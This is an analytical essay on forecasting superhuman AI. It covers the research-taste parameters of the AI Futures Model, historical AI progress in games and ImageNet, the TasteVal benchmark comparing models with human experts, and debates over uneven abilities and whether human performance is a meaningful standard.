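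The forecasters' guesses about this range are not very consistent. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland speculated that the best researcher across 1,000 or a million Earths might have about ten times the taste of the best one here. On the scale in the table, a thousand Earths would raise the best researcher from 3.1 standard deviations to 4.8, which only doubles their taste. A tenfold increase would take about 100 trillion Earths. The 2025 guess could still be right if exceptional talent is more common than a normal curve implies, but then the later conversion to standard deviations would be wrong.

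### How fast AI crossed the human range in the past

AI took decades to pass through the human range in draughts, Go and chess, although Yudkowsky's comparison of a village idiot with Einstein suggests that it should do so quickly. AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, collected histories of how long AI took to get from beginner level to the top. It gives more than 30 years for English draughts, and its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than 30 years for Go, from before 1987 to 2017. Chess took about four decades, from the first complete programs in the late 1950s to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997.

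AI crossed the range of human ability much more slowly in StarCraft, a strategy game, than in recognising objects in photographs. In StarCraft, it took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020). AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) finds that AI needed over 14 years to recognise objects as well as an untrained person, but only three more to match a trained one.

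One reason for the difference is that the human range is wider for some skills than others. Years of study separate a Go beginner from a champion, while most people can recognise a dog without training. AI research is more like Go, since the average person can't do it at all.

These histories are a poor guide to how many years AI will take to cross the range in research. Only small groups worked on Go and chess programs, and they spent much of the time waiting for faster computers. Today's developers increase their computing power much faster and employ far more people. The histories do show that AI can take a long time to get from the level of a weak human to that of a strong one, and that it doesn't stop improving once it passes the best humans. Go programs had improved further within three years of passing the best players.

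### Research taste in 2026

Until recently, forecasters had to guess where AI's research taste fell within the human range. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research led Lifland to change his settings in August, and P-Zero published its measurements in October. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks.

They kept the tasks secret so that developers couldn't train models on them, but published a similar task that they hadn't used. In it, the researcher has about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages, and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score measures how well the trained model predicts high-quality text in all nine languages.

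To separate taste from coding, Jaffe and Sherburn didn't let the humans or the models they were testing write any code. Instead, the human or model described an experiment, and a separate AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, ran it and reported the result. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 chip. The human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and P-Zero paid them to read up on the subject beforehand. The best human attempt at each task was the standard for comparison.

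Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste mainly by compute efficiency. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and an AI reaches it in 20, the AI is twice as efficient. They also compared final scores, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Model | Compute efficiency (best expert = 1) | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
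| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), but its final score was only 14% higher. Efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. Final scores have doubled about every 15 months, with no clear acceleration. The two measures can diverge because late improvements are hard to find. An AI that reaches the expert's final score in half the time may improve on it only slightly in the other half.

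Efficiency is more useful than final scores for estimating how much AI speeds up research, because doubling it has the same effect as giving a researcher twice as long on the same chip. Final scores are better evidence of how far AI has moved beyond people, and by that measure its lead is still small.

The human standard in TasteVal is also lower than the one in the AI Futures Model. TasteVal had 24 experts and eight tasks, so on each task the AI had to beat the best of about three people, while an SAR has to match the best researcher at a leading company. On the scale used earlier, the best of three typical researchers has about 1.4 times the median researcher's taste. If the experts were typical of a company's staff and the two measures of taste were equivalent, Opus 5.5 would be at about 3.3 times the median, close to Lifland's original figure of 3.7 for the best researcher. However, given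 the interval in TasteVal, Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.6 to 6 times the median.

This probably overstates AI's taste in real research. Every task came with a quick and reliable score, which researchers at AI companies rarely have. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the experts never tried this version and might have done worse too. The models were also bad at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied by chance, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

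TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post from December 2025, calls this strategic taste and distinguishes it from the tactical taste needed to carry a project through. AI seems weaker at judging projects in advance. Anthropic tested this with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research that records which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The company estimates that other human researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

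Producing novel ideas may be another weakness. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a main component new to the research literature. They then checked about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts and still found none. But the human experts' submissions had none either. Of those, 72% combined published methods, 20% only adjusted a standard one, and 8% changed part of a published method. The tasks may not have required new inventions, or 40 hours of computing may have been too little to develop one.

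On the other hand, the comparison was unfair to AI on cost. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human expert, so a company could afford about 30 AI attempts for the price of one human attempt.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their measured growth rate into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's August settings. This raised the probability of a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone keeps progress accelerating, from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for ASI from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the parts of taste they didn't measure improve just as quickly and that the recent trend continues. Assuming the trend continues is a large assumption, since it covers less than a year.

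Their results also address whether AI progress can sustain itself without more staff or training compute, which Cunningham and colleagues had doubted. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, better taste would be enough to sustain progress across most of the plausible range of one key parameter. If people still received a third of the money, it would be enough only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

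### Mathematics and the comparison with whole fields

Some AI results in mathematics already go beyond what whole communities of specialists had achieved. Genewein and colleagues list a proof, checked in the programming language Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the speed of quantum computers. They also list candidate refutations by Anthropic's Claude and by OpenAI of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture about how fast a computer can solve 3-SAT. OpenAI's AI also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch.

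Google DeepMind's definition of ASI requires AI to outperform large groups reliably, on virtually any problem someone gives it. Solving one problem that a whole field had failed to solve doesn't meet that standard, just as a human mathematician who proves something nobody had managed to prove isn't therefore better than all other mathematicians combined. A list of successes also leaves out the problems on which the AI failed. But the successes do show that AI trained on human work can surpass the best humans in at least one important thing.

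### How much room there is above the best humans

Kokotajlo and Lifland think that AI at the limits of intelligence would be at least 1,000 times as good as the best humans at choosing experiments, meaning that it would need at most a thousandth of the resources to make the same progress. The speedups in AI 2027 depend on AI being able to far surpass the best humans at this, because experiments would otherwise become a severe bottleneck.

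Their argument starts with the differences between people. In their survey, for example, the gap in research taste between a company's best and median researchers was 3.25-fold. They guess that the company's median researcher is three to ten times as good as the median AI researcher worldwide. They see no sign that the differences shrink towards the top, which would happen if the best people were close to a limit.

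They then use an analogy with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The Great Pyramid, for example, has stood for thousands of years and will probably stand for thousands more. By the same reasoning, the best possible human researcher might be as far above today's best as today's best are above their ordinary colleagues.

AI could go further because it doesn't have to be built like a person. Designers could change its size, structure and way of learning, and AI researchers could search through far more designs than evolution has tried. The human brain is also inefficient in some ways. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea until it is too deep to stand and then wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

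The argument makes it likely that there is some room above the best humans, since it would be a strange coincidence if the best living researcher were exactly at the ceiling. But it doesn't support a factor close to 1,000, which would take about six more steps as large as the one from a company's median researcher to its best. The analogy with Lindy's law supports one more such step, or a total factor of 10 to 33 if the range starts with the median AI researcher worldwide. The rest of the 1,000 depends on what non-human designs could achieve, and the forecasters have no measurements of that.

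The number of experiments in a project also puts a practical limit on how much better choices can save. In TasteVal, the experts proposed about 49 experiments per attempt, so an AI that chose perfectly and needed only one would be about 49 times as efficient. Any further gain would have to come from making that one experiment smaller. A company runs far more experiments than that, so a factor of 1,000 isn't impossible for its research as a whole, but it's hard to see how AI could achieve it on a single project of ordinary size.

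Chance also limits how well AI can predict the results of experiments, and therefore how many experiments it can skip. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. The best models have closed about half the gap between a simple guess (that the score will be the same as last time) and the best possible prediction. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by late 2030. Even a perfect predictor's error would be about a third as large as the simple guess's, because repeating the same experiment gives slightly different results. AI could still improve its research by thinking of better experiments.

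Chess is the best example on the other side, since programs kept improving after they passed the best players. But chess has fixed rules and a program can play millions of games against itself, while researchers have to find out how the world works by testing it. The models that need a factor of 1,000 therefore assume that AI can surpass the best humans by as much in research as in a game. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are very uncertain about the ceiling. They think AI 2027 would go much the same way if the total speedup levelled off at 1,000, although in the scenario it rises to a million by 2035. They chose the higher number partly because AI might make discoveries that people would never make, just as chimpanzees would never have made ours. The speedup for such a discovery is infinite, which suggests that comparing AI with human speed is no longer useful at that point.

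### Uneven ability

Many critics say that "human-level AI" will never arrive on a single date, because AI is far better than people at some things and worse at others. Genewein and colleagues agree that AI's abilities may well remain uneven.

The wording of a milestone's definition can move its date by years, even when forecasters agree about everything AI can do. Suppose there are ten skills, and AI passes the best humans at one more of them each year, starting in 2024. A milestone that requires most of the skills arrives in 2029, when AI passes the best humans at the sixth. A milestone that requires all ten arrives in 2033. By then AI has been ahead at the first skill for nine years and may be far better at it than any person.

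Models that put AI on a single scale hide this problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a typical formula for combining many tests into one measure:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

C is the AI's capability, D is the difficulty of the test and α describes how widely the difficulty of its questions varies. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%, so an AI whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The formula predicts that two AIs with the same C will get the same score on every test, even if one is good at mathematics and bad at writing and the other is the reverse. The paper acknowledges that its method assumes a single number can capture capability.

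The AI Futures Model avoids some of this by treating coding and research taste as separate skills, so AI can automate one years before the other. It is weaker on abilities outside AI research. The forecasters call their conversion from research ability to general ability very rough, so their dates for TED-AI and ASI are less reliable than their dates for an SAR.

The unevenness of AI's abilities is a strong objection to asking when AI will reach human level, but a much weaker one to milestones that name a specific job. A company can find out whether it still needs its programmers without deciding whether the AI is as intelligent as they are. The last stages are harder to define this way because they cover virtually all jobs. One persistent weakness could delay them for years after AI had transformed everything else.

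### A standard that moves

People also get more capable as their tools improve. A mathematician with a modern AI can solve problems that nobody could solve in 2010, so the level an AI must reach to beat the best humans may keep rising.

Most of the models specify which year's tools humans are assumed to have. Bostrom uses the tools of 2014, Google DeepMind those of 2010, and the AI Futures Project those of the present day. The choice of year matters because experts in 2010 had no language models, while today's researchers have coding agents that do much of their work. An AI that meets a standard set by one year's tools might therefore fall short of the same standard with a later date.

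TasteVal shows how hard it is to measure people without their tools. It barred its experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, but Claude Opus 4.8 wrote all their code. Their scores therefore don't measure how well humans do unaided, or how well researchers do when working as they normally would in 2026.

Genewein and colleagues considered a different definition that doesn't depend on a date. An AI would count as an ASI once adding a large group of humans to it made practically no difference to what it could do. This might be a much higher standard than the one they chose, because people could still contribute something useful long after AI had surpassed them. They rejected it partly because it could lead readers to think, wrongly, that people would no longer matter, when people would still have to decide what was worth doing.

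A fixed date is better for tracking how much AI itself has improved, but comparing AI alone with people working with AI matters more for estimating how fast research will go. If people keep contributing a lot, an SAR and its human colleagues could do research faster than the model predicts for the SAR alone.

### Are humans a good standard at all?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, reject the human standard more completely in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that human intelligence only seems general because people can't see what they can't do. Evolution made humans good at what they needed to survive, such as moving around and understanding what they see, but they are poor at a huge range of other tasks.

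Goldfeder and colleagues use the chess champion Magnus Carlsen as their main example. Because a program that plays much better than he does isn't particularly hard to write, they conclude that he is good only by the standards of a species that is bad at chess. They also mention that some animals navigate by echolocation much better than people can.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited amounts of all three, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

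One proposal is to replace the concept of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to beat people at anything important that people do and could also do useful things that people can't. Its proponents would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. They expect specialised systems to do best, because an AI with limited resources that tries to learn everything will be worse at each task than one that concentrates on a few.

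Genewein and colleagues are right that the best human performance isn't a natural limit, and the chess example supports Kokotajlo and Lifland's view that higher performance is possible. But staged models don't depend on human intelligence being general. AI research is work that people do now, so it makes sense to ask when AI could do it without them. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad a test of intelligence could limit it to tasks of current or future human interest.

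The AI Futures Model's definitions already include some adaptability, since a TED-AI or ASI has three months and a large technology company's resources to prepare for each job. A group of specialised AIs might meet this requirement just as a single general AI might, if a company could train them all in that time. The argument for specialisation is a bigger problem for AI 2027's last stage, which relies on research skill carrying over to other fields. If AI must learn most fields separately, each will need its own data and practice.
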